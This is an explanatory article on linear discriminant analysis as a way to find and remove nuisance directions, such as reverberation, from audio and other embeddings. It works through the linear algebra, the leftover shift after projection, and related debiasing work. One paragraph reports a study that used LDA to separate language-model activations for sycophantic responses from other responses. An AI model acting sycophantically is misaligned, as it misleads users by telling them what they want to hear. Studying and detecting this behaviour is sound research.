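# Linear discriminant analysis as a tool for finding and removing nuisance directions in embeddings

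## What is a nuisance direction, and why would anyone remove one?

An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained neural network uses to represent an input, such as a sound clip, an image or a word. Audio networks typically produce between a hundred and a few thousand numbers per clip. VGGish, an older network, produces 128, and OpenL3 produces 512. An embedding of D numbers is a vector x, or equivalently a point in D-dimensional space. Inputs with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together in that space.

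A nuisance direction is a direction in the embedding space along which embeddings move when something irrelevant about the input changes, such as the microphone or the room. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical statistical method for telling two groups of points apart, is one way to find such a direction. Orthogonal projection can then remove it from every embedding in a single operation that takes little computation.

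### Reusing an embedding

Most people who use embeddings download a trained network instead of training one themselves. They run their clips through it once and fit a small classifier to the output. This is usually logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *MAEB* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 50 audio models on 30 tasks, and used logistic regression fitted to just eight labelled examples per class for the classification tasks. Leaving the network unchanged saves compute, but it also means that the embeddings contain whatever the network encodes, including information the user doesn't want.

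Adding artificial reverberation to a three-second cello clip recorded in a dry room changes the clip's embedding, although a listener still hears a cello playing the same notes. This example comes from *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). If the task is to name the instrument, the reverberation is a nuisance, meaning a property of the input that the task should ignore. Adding it is a transformation, a known alteration that changes the nuisance and keeps the content. The clip's displacement is the embedding of the reverberant clip minus the embedding of the dry one. The mean shift, δ, is the average displacement over many clips.

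A classifier that learned "cello" from dry clips may fail on reverberant ones, because reverberation can move their embeddings outside the region it learned. The problem is worse when the nuisance correlates with the labels in the training data. If every cello clip came from a concert hall and every guitar clip from a studio, logistic regression could score very well by detecting the hall.

The same problem occurs in medicine, where the stakes are higher. In pathology, where networks embed images of tissue, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that embeddings cluster more strongly by medical center than by tissue or cancer type. Virchow2 was the only tested model in which an image's nearest neighbors shared its cancer type more often than its medical center.

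### The task decides what is a nuisance

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) define a nuisance for a task y as a random variable n that affects the data but is statistically independent of y. They call a representation invariant to n if it is independent of n.

The formal definition is stricter than everyday usage. Organ recordings often come from churches, so in a natural collection of music, reverberation carries some information about the instrument and is not formally a nuisance. Artificial transformations avoid this problem. If an experimenter adds the same range of reverberation to every clip, the added reverberation is independent of the instrument by construction.

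A direction is a nuisance only with respect to a particular task. *Visual Representations* (2014) argues that if nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is the trivial one that stores all the data. Some tasks need nearly all of it. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026) describes training a decoder to rebuild the original recording from its embedding, and for that purpose the echo of the room is part of the signal.

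Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, likewise treat reverberation as the thing to predict. They added synthetic reverberation to speech and reset the volume so that loudness could not reveal the answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple model that tests what information can be read from embeddings, to predict how long the sound takes to decay. Across CLAP, a network trained on paired audio and text, and eight other audio models, the probe explained at least 87% of the variation in decay time. For someone classifying instruments, this is worrying because the embeddings clearly encode reverberation, but encouraging because a single weighted sum of their coordinates captures most of the variation in decay time.

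By contrast, no probe could recover loudness from three of the models (Wav2Vec2, WavLM-Large and MERT), which normalize the signal's amplitude before or during encoding. A nuisance that the network already discards does not need to be removed from the embeddings.

A probe can score highly even when training did not put the information there. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) probed networks for brain scans to predict which hospital or university had made each scan, and scored about 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw image, shrunk to 12 points along each side, did just as well. Better pretraining data would probably not help much with nuisances of this kind, which is one argument for correcting the embeddings afterward.

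### Sensitivity and robustness

Sensitivity is how far the embedding moves when the input changes, and robustness is whether performance on a particular task holds up after the change. The two are often linked, but an embedding can move a long way without affecting performance if it moves in a direction to which the classifier gives no weight.

In *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound*, Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2022) altered city recordings by adding reverberation, changing the volume, and filtering out high or low frequencies. They tried three distances between the original and altered embeddings as measures of sensitivity. To measure robustness, they trained logistic regression on the original clips and tested it on the altered ones.

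The distance that best tracked the loss of accuracy compares the mean and covariance of the two sets. The mean is the average embedding, coordinate by coordinate. The covariance is a D-by-D table of how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates rise and fall together. Covariance matters later because it determines whether a shift counts as large or small. A shift of 3 is large along a coordinate that normally varies by 1, but small along one that varies by 50.

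The distance still could not replace the accuracy test. On one dataset, the OpenL3 embeddings shifted more by this measure than those of another network, YAMNet, and their accuracy fell more steeply, but OpenL3's worst accuracy was still better than YAMNet's. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of measurement complement each other.

How far an embedding moves when something changes is also a poor guide to how well a probe can read that change. *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings of simulated scenes that differed only in the room or only in the sound source. The embeddings from some of the encoders with the best probe results moved relatively little, while those from two weaker encoders moved a lot.

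Anyone who edits embeddings to improve robustness must also decide whether to keep the existing classifier frozen or retrain it on the edited embeddings. This choice can change how well a method appears to work. Rahbar removed the directions that predict scanning site and found no harm to classifiers for sex and autism diagnosis trained on the edited embeddings. But the edit did harm a decoder that Rahbar had already trained to outline brain structures. Its overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Removing the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83.

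Two other differences confound the comparison. Outlining structures takes far more detail than predicting one label, and the collapse came from removing directions at all five stages of the network (removal at the last stage alone had no measurable effect). Still, refitting a decoder lets it adjust to the loss of directions it had learned to rely on, which a fixed decoder can't do.

### The arithmetic of deleting a direction

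The dot product of two vectors, a·b, multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles. A unit vector has length one. If u is a unit vector, then u·x is how far x extends in the direction of u.

A linear classifier with weights v and an offset b gives the embedding x the score v·x + b. Suppose a nuisance adds the shift δ to the embedding. The change in the score is

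(v·(x + δ) + b) − (v·x + b) = v·δ.

The change in score doesn't depend on x or b, so it is the same for every clip. It is zero exactly when v·δ = 0, that is, when the weights are at right angles to the shift. Removing nuisance directions relies on this fact.

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates instead of 512. The dry cello has the embedding (2, 1), and reverberation adds (3, 4), which moves it to (5, 5). A classifier with weights (1, −1) gives the dry clip a score of 1 and the reverberant clip a score of 0. If the threshold for "cello" is 0.5, the classifier misses the cello in the reverberant clip. A classifier with weights (4, −3) gives both clips a score of 5, because reverberation adds 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0 to the score.

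One could impose this condition on the classifier during training, but that takes a special fitting procedure, and every new task needs it again. Orthogonal projection changes the embeddings instead:

x' = (I − uuᵀ)x = x − (u·x)u.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and uuᵀ is the matrix that gives the part of x lying along u. Multiplying x by I − uuᵀ therefore subtracts that part from x.

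In the example, the shift (3, 4) has length 5, so the unit vector along it is u = (0.6, 0.8). For the dry clip, u·x = 2, and subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the reverberant clip, u·x = 7, and subtracting 7u = (4.2, 5.6) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two embeddings are now identical, so no classifier can tell the clips apart, and the weights (1, −1) that failed before give both a score of 1.4.

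Projecting the embeddings changes the scores in the same way as projecting the weights, since v·x' = v'·x with v' = (I − uuᵀ)v. In the example, the weights (1, −1) become (1.12, −0.84), a multiple of (4, −3). So editing the embeddings once in effect imposes the condition v·u = 0 on every linear classifier later applied to them.

Removing u has drawbacks, even in this small example. The dry clip's score went from 1 to 1.4, so a frozen classifier may now have its threshold in the wrong place. More seriously, the removal also deletes any other information that lay along u. A dry viola at (2.6, 1.8) now lands on (0.8, −0.6), the same point as the cello. With 512 coordinates the loss looks much milder because 511 dimensions remain, but its severity depends on what the deleted dimension held.

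The example is also simplified, in that it has one clip with one displacement, and u points exactly along it. Real clips each have their own displacement, and δ is only the average. If v·δ = 0, reverberation leaves the classifier's average score unchanged but can still raise or lower the scores of individual clips.

### From word embeddings to audio

Deleting a direction became widely known through work on gender stereotypes in text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings trained on news articles, where the difference between "man" and "woman" resembled the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and computed the difference within each pair. The differences were not parallel, but principal component analysis, which finds the direction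 of greatest variation, found one direction that accounted for far more of the variation than any other. They subtracted the component along this direction from the embeddings of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the results to length one. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word was equally close to both.

The correction appeared to work very well. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies from the original embeddings to be stereotyped, compared with 6% after the correction. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality barely changed, and the largest drop was from 54.5 to 54.1.

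Later work found that removing a gender direction can leave a good part of the bias in place. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) projected out the difference between "himself" and "herself" and measured how strongly male and female names were associated with words for work and family. The gap between the names narrowed by 37.5% on one list and 66% on a longer one. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that such corrections mostly hide the bias, because the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender and could be used to recover it. Both findings are consistent with the algebra, since projection only guarantees a zero component along u. A direction that largely captures gender need not capture all of it, so other dimensions can still contain some.

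Speaker recognition engineers had long used a related method, nuisance attribute projection, to reduce the effect of differences between telephone channels. *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings* (Wang, Richard and McFee, 2023) introduced LDA to work on pretrained audio embeddings, using it to separate two collections of recordings. Deng and colleagues then used it to separate original clips from altered ones. LDA doesn't require matching each altered clip to its original, so it requires less information about the data than the word-pair method did.

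People remove nuisance directions in the hope that a network stores reverberation, loudness, or the choice of microphone mainly along one direction that the task doesn't need. If so, a user with a few sets of recordings and no access to the network's training could find that direction and subtract it from every embedding without changing the network.

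## How does LDA turn original and transformed examples into one direction?

LDA needs two labelled groups of embeddings. Anyone who can apply the transformation can produce both without labelling anything by hand, because the label only records whether a clip is an original. Deng and colleagues did this for four audio effects, one at a time. With reverberation as the example, the recipe has six steps:

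1. Embed the original clips. These embeddings are class 0.
2. Add reverberation to every clip at a range of strengths, from a tiny room to a very large one, and embed all the results. These embeddings are class 1, whatever the strength.
3. Average each class to get the means μ₀ and μ₁, and subtract them to get the mean shift, δ = μ₁ − μ₀.
4. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, then compute the covariance of what remains, over both classes together. This is the within-class covariance, Σ.
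5. Solve the equation Σw = δ. The solution is the discriminant direction, w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ.
6. Divide w by its length to get a unit vector u, and project u out of every embedding.

Step 5 fails if Σ has no inverse, which happens when there are too few examples. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ.

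LDA does not use the labels of the eventual task, such as instrument names. Wang and colleagues used two music datasets as the classes and had to assume only that an instrument classifier should treat them alike. The original and transformed examples also don't need to be matched in pairs, because shuffling the clips within each class would not change the means or Σ, so w would stay the same.

LDA returns a single direction here because the means of the two classes, original and transformed, differ by a single vector. With C classes, LDA returns at most C − 1 directions, so an experimenter could get several by making each strength of reverberation its own class. Wang and colleagues instead fitted a separate two-class LDA within each of four musical genres and removed the subspace spanned by the four resulting directions.

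### Fisher's ratio

The formula in step 5 comes from Fisher (1936), *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*. Fisher wanted to tell species of iris apart using the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. He looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that made the gap between two species' means largest relative to the standard deviation within a species.

The same question applies to embeddings. Take any direction u and reduce each embedding to the number u·x. The two class means are then u·δ apart, and the variance within a class is uᵀΣu. Fisher's ratio, squared so that the sign of the gap doesn't matter, is

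J(u) = (u·δ)² / (uᵀΣu).

Doubling u multiplies the top and the bottom by four, so J depends only on the direction of u and not on its length. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to u to zero. After cancelling common factors, this gives

Σu = [(uᵀΣu) / (u·δ)] δ.

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so Σu must be a multiple of δ, and u must be a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. The cancelling is valid only if u·δ isn't zero, but directions with u·δ = 0 have J = 0, which is the minimum. Every other stationary point lies along Σ⁻¹δ, so that direction gives the maximum. Substituting it into the ratio gives the maximum value, J = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

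This derivation uses means and covariances but doesn't assume that the embeddings follow any particular distribution. Mardia points out in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) that Fisher didn't assume one either when he set up the problem. Fisher used the normal distribution only later in his own paper, to calculate how often the rule would misclassify a flower.

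### The same direction from two Gaussian classes

The second derivation starts from probabilities. Suppose each class follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution, with its own mean but the same covariance Σ. The density of class k at the point x is then proportional to

exp(−½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)).

Let π₀ and π₁ be the proportions of originals and transformed clips. The clip at x is more likely to be a transformed one if π₁ times the density of class 1 exceeds π₀ times the density of class 0, or equivalently if the logarithm of their ratio is positive. Expanding the two exponents produces the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x in both, and the subtraction cancels it. What remains is linear in x:

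log ratio = w·x − w·(μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + log(π₁/π₀), with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

The rule is therefore to call a clip transformed if w·x > c, where

c = w·(μ₀ + μ₁)/2 − log(π₁/π₀).

Ghojogh and Crowley (2019) give the full derivation in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, and also derive the case where the two covariances differ. When they differ, the quadratic terms don't cancel and the best boundary is curved, so no single direction contains all the information about the class.

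The Gaussian assumption gives a stronger result than Fisher's argument, which shows only that w is the best direction by one measure, Fisher's ratio. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, no classifier, linear or curved, can be more accurate than the rule w·x > c. Embeddings rarely meet these conditions exactly. When they don't, w still maximizes Fisher's ratio, but another classifier may be more accurate.

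### Class proportions and the choice of covariance

The proportions π₀ and π₁ appear in c but not in the formula for w. In this recipe, the classes are usually very unequal. With ten strengths of reverberation, each original contributes one embedding to class 0 and ten to class 1. The log term is then log 10, or about 2.3, which lowers the threshold and can cause most originals to be classified as transformed. The lower threshold would have to be corrected in a reverberation detector, but it doesn't matter for projecting out the direction, because step 6 never uses c.

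Class proportions can still affect w indirectly, through Σ. Ghojogh and Crowley estimate Σ as an average of the two class covariances weighted by class size. With ten reverberation strengths, the transformed clips get 10/11 of the weight. This matters only if reverberation changes the covariance of the embeddings. Σ then mostly describes the reverberant clips, which changes w. Giving the two classes equal weight in step 4 would avoid this.

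Someone might also skip step 4 and use the total covariance T, which measures how all the embeddings vary around their common mean, regardless of class. T includes the gap between the classes as well as the variation within them:

T = Σ + π₀π₁δδᵀ.

Multiplying T by w = Σ⁻¹δ gives

Tw = δ + π₀π₁(δ·w)δ = (1 + π₀π₁ δ·w)δ.

This is again a multiple of δ, so T⁻¹δ differs from Σ⁻¹δ only in length, and step 6 removes that difference. Fisher (1938) showed this with a regression in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*. He gave every object in one class one number and every object in the other class another, then fitted a least-squares regression to predict that number from the measurements. The regression coefficients were proportional to those of the discriminant, so any software that fits least squares can find w.

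The same algebra applies to a possible problem with step 2. Class 1 mixes faint and heavy reverberation, so some of its within-class variation comes from the transformation itself. If every clip moved along the same straight line, and the strength determined only how far, the mixture of strengths would add a multiple of δδᵀ to Σ, and the direction of w would not change. If clips move along curves, or in different directions from one another, the extra variation does not have this form, and the direction of w generally does change.

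### What the inverse covariance does

If the embeddings vary equally in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and w points along δ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about activations, the internal numbers of a language model, and adds that LDA typically finds a different direction when the clusters have other shapes.

A two-dimensional example shows how the directions come apart. Let the originals have mean (0, 0), let the transformation add δ = (1, 0), and let the within-class covariance be

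Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Each coordinate has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. One could imagine that both coordinates rise with the brightness of the sound, while reverberation adds only to the first. The inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]],

so w = Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate gets a weight of −0.8, although the transformation never moves its mean.

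The weight on the second coordinate cancels noise from brightness. For example, an original clip at (1.2, 1.3) is brighter than average. It looks transformed if we use only its first coordinate, since 1.2 is closer to the transformed mean of 1 than to the original mean of 0. But brightness probably accounts for most of the 1.2, because the second coordinate is also high. Subtracting 0.8 × 1.3 leaves 0.16, which is below the halfway point of 0.5, so the clip is correctly classified as original. The weight also corrects the opposite error. A dull clip at (−0.9, −1) moves to (0.1, −1) after the transformation, and its first coordinate still looks like an original's. Its corrected score is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which correctly identifies it as transformed.

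The benefit over all clips follows from the variances. Along (1, −0.8), the class means are still 1 apart, but the variance within a class is

1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36.

The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, so the classes are 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations apart. This equals the Mahalanobis distance between them, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

For Gaussian classes, the separation determines the accuracy. *StatPatternRecognition*, a paper on a particle physics software package, notes that the discriminant score is Gaussian in each class when the covariances are equal. If the classes are also equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the two means, 0.83 standard deviations from each, so about 80% of each class falls on the correct side. The table compares LDA with other ways of reducing the two coordinates to one number.

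| Number computed from the embedding | Gap between means | Standard deviation | Separation | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, which is the direction of δ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| First minus second | 1 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 79% |
| First minus 0.8 × second, which is the direction of w | 1 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 80% |

The second coordinate is useless for the classification by itself, but including it raises the accuracy from 69% to 80%.

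We can also understand the inverse through the principal axes of the cloud of embeddings, the perpendicular directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. In the example, the axes are (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and (1, −1), with variance 0.2. The shift (1, 0) has equal components along both. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each component by the variance along its axis, so the component along (1, −1) becomes nine times as large as the other. This is why w is close to (1, −1), and why subtracting the second coordinate from the first is already 79% accurate.

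With hundreds of coordinates, the variances along different axes can differ by far more than a factor of nine. A tiny shift along an axis where the embeddings barely vary can then contribute more to w than a large shift along an axis where they vary a lot. In the example, the angle between w and δ is 39 degrees. The angle is always less than 90 degrees, because w·δ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is positive. But if the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the cosine of the angle can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 10,000, that is 0.02, or an angle of about 89 degrees. This worst case requires a δ that combines the highest-variance and lowest-variance axes in specific proportions.

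An LDA direction can separate two classes well whether it accounts for most of the variance in the data or almost none. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used LDA to separate language model activations for sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear, from activations for other responses. The two classes separated cleanly in both models tested. In Gemma, the discriminant direction held only 0.1% of the total variance, while the largest principal axis of what remained held 46.6%. In Llama, the discriminant direction held 84.7%. A share that large is possible when the classes are far apart, because the total variance includes the gap between them.

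### Keeping the direction or discarding it

Most people who use LDA keep the discriminant direction and discard everything else. For example, *LLM-AUG* (2026), which generates extra training data for wireless tasks, projects embeddings onto the directions that best separate the classes and works with the resulting shorter vectors. This can work well. In Mardia's analysis of Fisher's irises, a single weighted sum of the four measurements assigned 148 of the 150 flowers to the correct one of three species, although the weights were computed from those same flowers.

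When the aim is to keep only w·x, the weight on the second coordinate in the example only helps, because it makes w·x more accurate. It doesn't matter that the transformation didn't change that coordinate.

Nuisance removal discards w·x and keeps the other D − 1 dimensions. Scaled to unit length, w is (0.78, −0.62), and projecting it out subtracts a multiple of this vector from each embedding. Because w has a nonzero weight on the second coordinate, the subtraction changes that coordinate for nearly every clip, even though the transformation never moved it. The subtraction also may not remove the whole shift in the first coordinate, because w is chosen to maximize the accuracy of a measurement and need not point in the direction the embeddings move.

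Rescaling the coordinates before fitting LDA, for instance to give them all a variance of 1, doesn't affect LDA as a classifier, but it does change what the orthogonal projection removes. If the second coordinate were ten times as large, the covariance would become [[1, 8], [8, 100]], and w would be proportional to (1, −0.08). Every clip would get the same score as before, because the smaller weight makes up for the larger coordinate. But the angle between w and δ would fall from 39 degrees to about 5, so the projection would remove a different part of each embedding.

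One can also use LDA to find the direction and then edit the embeddings another way. Users scale the embeddings from many networks, including the image and text model CLIP, to length one, and subtracting a component generally changes their length. In *IsoAct*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Fisher's criterion to find directions that predict the age, gender or race of people in photographs. They then rotated each embedding, which preserves its length, to bring its component along the direction close to that of a neutral reference.

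Each score is how far a linear probe's performance fell from its original level (0) toward the level it reaches with shuffled labels (1). On CLIP embeddings, the rotation scored 0.92 for age, 0.80 for race and 0.43 for gender. A competing method that projects out a subspace and adds back a neutral mean scored 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82, so the rotation was better only for age. Both methods kept nearly 99% or more of CLIP's original performance at finding the image that matches a caption.

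## Does projecting out the LDA direction remove the shift?

Projecting out the LDA direction w generally does not remove the shift. It sets the component of every embedding along w to zero, so the rule that LDA fitted, w·x > c, can no longer separate originals from transformed clips. But the class means usually still differ in the remaining D − 1 dimensions, and a new linear classifier can use that difference. The projection removes the whole mean shift δ only when w is parallel to δ.

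### Equal means and linear guardedness

Removing a nuisance should ideally leave the embeddings linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor of the class beats a constant guess, which gives every clip the same score. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds exactly when the class means are equal.

"Beats" here means having a lower average loss, where the loss can be any function that is convex in the score, such as squared error or cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimizes. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several points is never below its value at the average point.

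Suppose first that both classes have mean μ, and take any linear predictor with score a·x + b. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss within a class is at least the loss from giving every clip in the class the class's average score. That average is a·μ + b in both classes, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess of a·μ + b.

Now suppose that the means differ. Label the originals 0 and the transformed clips 1, and use squared error, for which the best constant guess is π₁, the proportion of transformed clips. Replace it with the linear prediction π₁ + ε δ·(x − m), where m is the mean of all the embeddings and ε is a small positive number. The average squared error changes by

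−2ε π₀π₁‖δ‖² + ε²V,

where V is the variance of δ·x. For a small enough ε the first term outweighs the second, so the error falls and the linear predictor beats the constant. Belrose and colleagues prove this half of the theorem with cross-entropy, so the result also applies to logistic regression.

Multiplying every embedding by a matrix P changes the mean shift from δ to Pδ. By the theorem, the edited embeddings are therefore linearly guarded exactly when Pδ = 0. This condition does not depend on the covariance.

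Linear guardedness concerns average loss, and it doesn't force accuracy down to chance. Suppose that along some direction every original has the value 0, while two thirds of the transformed clips have the value −1 and one third have the value 2. Both classes have mean 0, but if they are equally common, a rule that labels a clip as transformed when its value is below −0.5 is right 83% of the time. Fitting a logistic regression would not produce this rule, because the weight that minimizes its loss is zero. A classifier with a curved boundary could separate the two classes perfectly.

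### What the projection leaves behind

For the orthogonal projection, P is I − uuᵀ, with u = w/‖w‖. The mean shift after the projection is therefore

δ' = δ − w(w·δ)/‖w‖².

Projecting out the LDA direction w removes the shift δ completely only if δ is a multiple of w. Otherwise, the removed and remaining parts of δ form the legs of a right triangle with δ as the hypotenuse. If θ is the angle between w and δ, a fraction sin θ of the shift's length remains.

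In the two-dimensional example, Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and δ = (1, 0), and w is proportional to (1, −0.8). Then w·δ = 1 and ‖w‖² = 1.64, so

δ' = (1, 0) − (1, −0.8)/1.64 = (0.39, 0.49).

The shift that remains after the projection has length 0.62, which is 62% of the original. The same thing happens to individual clips. Reverberation moves the bright clip from (1.2, 1.3) to (2.2, 1.3). After the projection, the original is at (1.10, 1.38) and the reverberant version is at (1.49, 1.87). The two are closer together than before, but they now differ in both coordinates.

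A newly trained probe can still detect the reverberation. All the edited embeddings lie on the line through the origin in the direction (0.8, 1), perpendicular to w. Along this line the class means are 0.62 apart, or 0.47 standard deviations, since the standard deviation within each class is 1.33. For equally common Gaussian classes, the best possible accuracy is about 59%, compared with 80% before the projection and 50% for guessing.

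Only 28% of the separation remains, so by this measure the projection did better than the 62% suggests. Most of the leftover shift lies along the axis (1, 1), where the embeddings vary so much that a shift is hard to detect. But a shift that a probe can barely detect can still change a task classifier's scores.

One could fit LDA again on the edited embeddings and project out the new direction. In two dimensions, this would remove the shift, but it would also delete the line (0.8, 1) and turn every embedding into the zero vector. Projecting out δ from the original embeddings would have equalized the means and kept the second coordinate.

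With more dimensions, repeated removal is less destructive but can still delete more dimensions than necessary. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier, projects out its weights, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part of speech from BERT embeddings. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always choosing the most common one. Their own method, which equalizes the class means directly, deleted 17. These figures don't apply to the two-class recipe, because there were 18 classes and the classifiers were not LDA. But the underlying problem is the same, because a direction that predicts the class well need not contain the difference between the class means.

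### A frozen classifier can become more sensitive

The shift changes the average score of a linear classifier with weights v by v·δ before the projection and by v·δ' after it. The table gives both values for several frozen classifiers in the example.

| Weights of the frozen classifier | Average shift in score before | Average shift in score after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8), the direction of w | 1 | 0 |
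| (1, −1) | 1 | −0.10 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.39 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.49 |

The projection helps most when the classifier's weights are close to w. It hardly helps the classifier that adds the two coordinates, and it harms the one that uses only the second coordinate. Reverberation caused no shift in that classifier before the projection, but it causes a shift of 0.49 afterward.

Suppose this last classifier labels a sound "bright" when the second coordinate is above 0. Before the edit, it labels half of the originals and half of the reverberant clips bright. After the edit, the share for the originals is still half, but the share for the reverberant clips rises to 68% if the classes are Gaussian, so the projection has made the classifier sensitive to reverberation.

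This happens because w has a negative weight on the second coordinate, so the projection adds a positive multiple of w·x to that coordinate. On average, w·x is higher for reverberant clips.

Refitting the classifier doesn't solve the problem in this example. Only one dimension is left, and the two class means differ along it, so the shift will affect any classifier that uses the edited embeddings at all. With hundreds of dimensions, refitting could produce weights at right angles to δ', but the projection does nothing to bring this about, and the classifier can't learn such weights are needed from training data that contain only originals.

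### When the two directions coincide

If w is parallel to δ, then Σ⁻¹δ = kδ for some number k. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives Σδ = δ/k, so δ is an eigenvector of Σ. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal axes of the within-class variation, which means the projection removes the whole shift exactly when δ lies along one of these axes.

If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, every direction is a principal axis and the condition always holds. In the example, the condition would hold if reverberation added the same amount to both coordinates. With δ = (1, 1), Σδ is (1.8, 1.8), so w also points along (1, 1) and the projection removes the whole shift.

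Projecting out w can leave most of the shift in place even when δ is close to a principal axis of Σ. Suppose the clips within each class differ greatly in how reverberant they are, which adds 100 to the variance of the first coordinate. The covariance becomes [[101, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and its largest principal axis is within half a degree of δ. But w is still proportional to (1, −0.8), because adding a multiple of δδᵀ to Σ never changes the direction of w. The angle between w and δ is still 39 degrees, and 62% of the shift remains after the projection.

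The spread of the variances limits how much of the shift can remain. If the largest variance along any axis is κ times the smallest, at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the shift's length remains. In the original example κ is 9, so the worst possible δ would keep 80% of its length. To guarantee that no more than 10% remains, κ would have to be below about 1.22, so the embeddings would have to vary almost equally in every direction. Embeddings with hundreds of correlated coordinates are unlikely to come close to that.

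Adding λI to Σ, the usual fix when Σ has no inverse, also turns w toward δ. In the example, λ = 1 reduces the remaining share from 62% to 37%, and λ = 9 reduces it to 8%. As λ grows, Σ matters less, and the method approaches projecting out δ. The λ that gives the most accurate classifier therefore may not remove the shift well.

Another option is whitening, a change of coordinates that turns Σ into the identity matrix. The discriminant direction is then the same as the direction of the mean shift, and one of the corrections that do equalize the means uses this.

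### Filters and patterns

Researchers who study brain recordings ran into the same problem. They often train a linear classifier to tell from a recording what a person is doing, such as imagining a movement of the left or right hand. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that large classifier weights can be badly misleading about which sensors pick up the relevant brain activity.

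Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to cancel the heartbeat, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel's weight is as large as the first's, although it contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

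Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and distinguish them from a pattern. A filter extracts a signal from the data, so it depends on everything that has to be cancelled as well as on the signal. A pattern describes how much each coordinate changes when the signal changes. In the model x = as + noise, where s is the signal and the noise is uncorrelated with it, a is the pattern.

They proved that each filter has exactly one corresponding pattern. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of the data times the filter. You can also get the pattern by regressing each coordinate of x on the extracted signal w·x and collecting the slopes.

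The LDA filter is w = Σ⁻¹δ, so multiplying it by Σ gives back δ. In the running example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along (1, 0), the direction of δ. Using the total covariance T instead of Σ gives the same direction, since Tw is also a multiple of δ.

Projecting out w usually fails because w is a filter, which only measures how transformed a clip looks. The transformation adds its pattern to the embeddings, so removing the shift requires subtracting that pattern.

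Projecting out the LDA direction leaves most of the shift in another example from Haufe and colleagues, who used it to discuss interpreting LDA's weights. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the covariance is [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]. LDA's weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first, even though its mean is the same in both classes. By the residual-shift formula, projecting out (1, 2) changes the shift from (3, 0) to (2.4, −1.2), which is 89% as long. If the classes are equally common, the best accuracy falls only from 99% to 90%, so this large residual shift is also easy to detect, unlike the one in the running example.

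They also ran simulations with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. Each of 100 datasets combined a weak signal, a strong distractor and random noise. They trained logistic regression with and without regularization, which penalizes large weights. The filters' correlations with the true pattern ranged from 0.44 to 0.76, and those of the patterns computed from the filters ranged from 0.96 to 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the class label did about as well as the computed patterns. For two classes, that covariance is a multiple of the difference between the class means.

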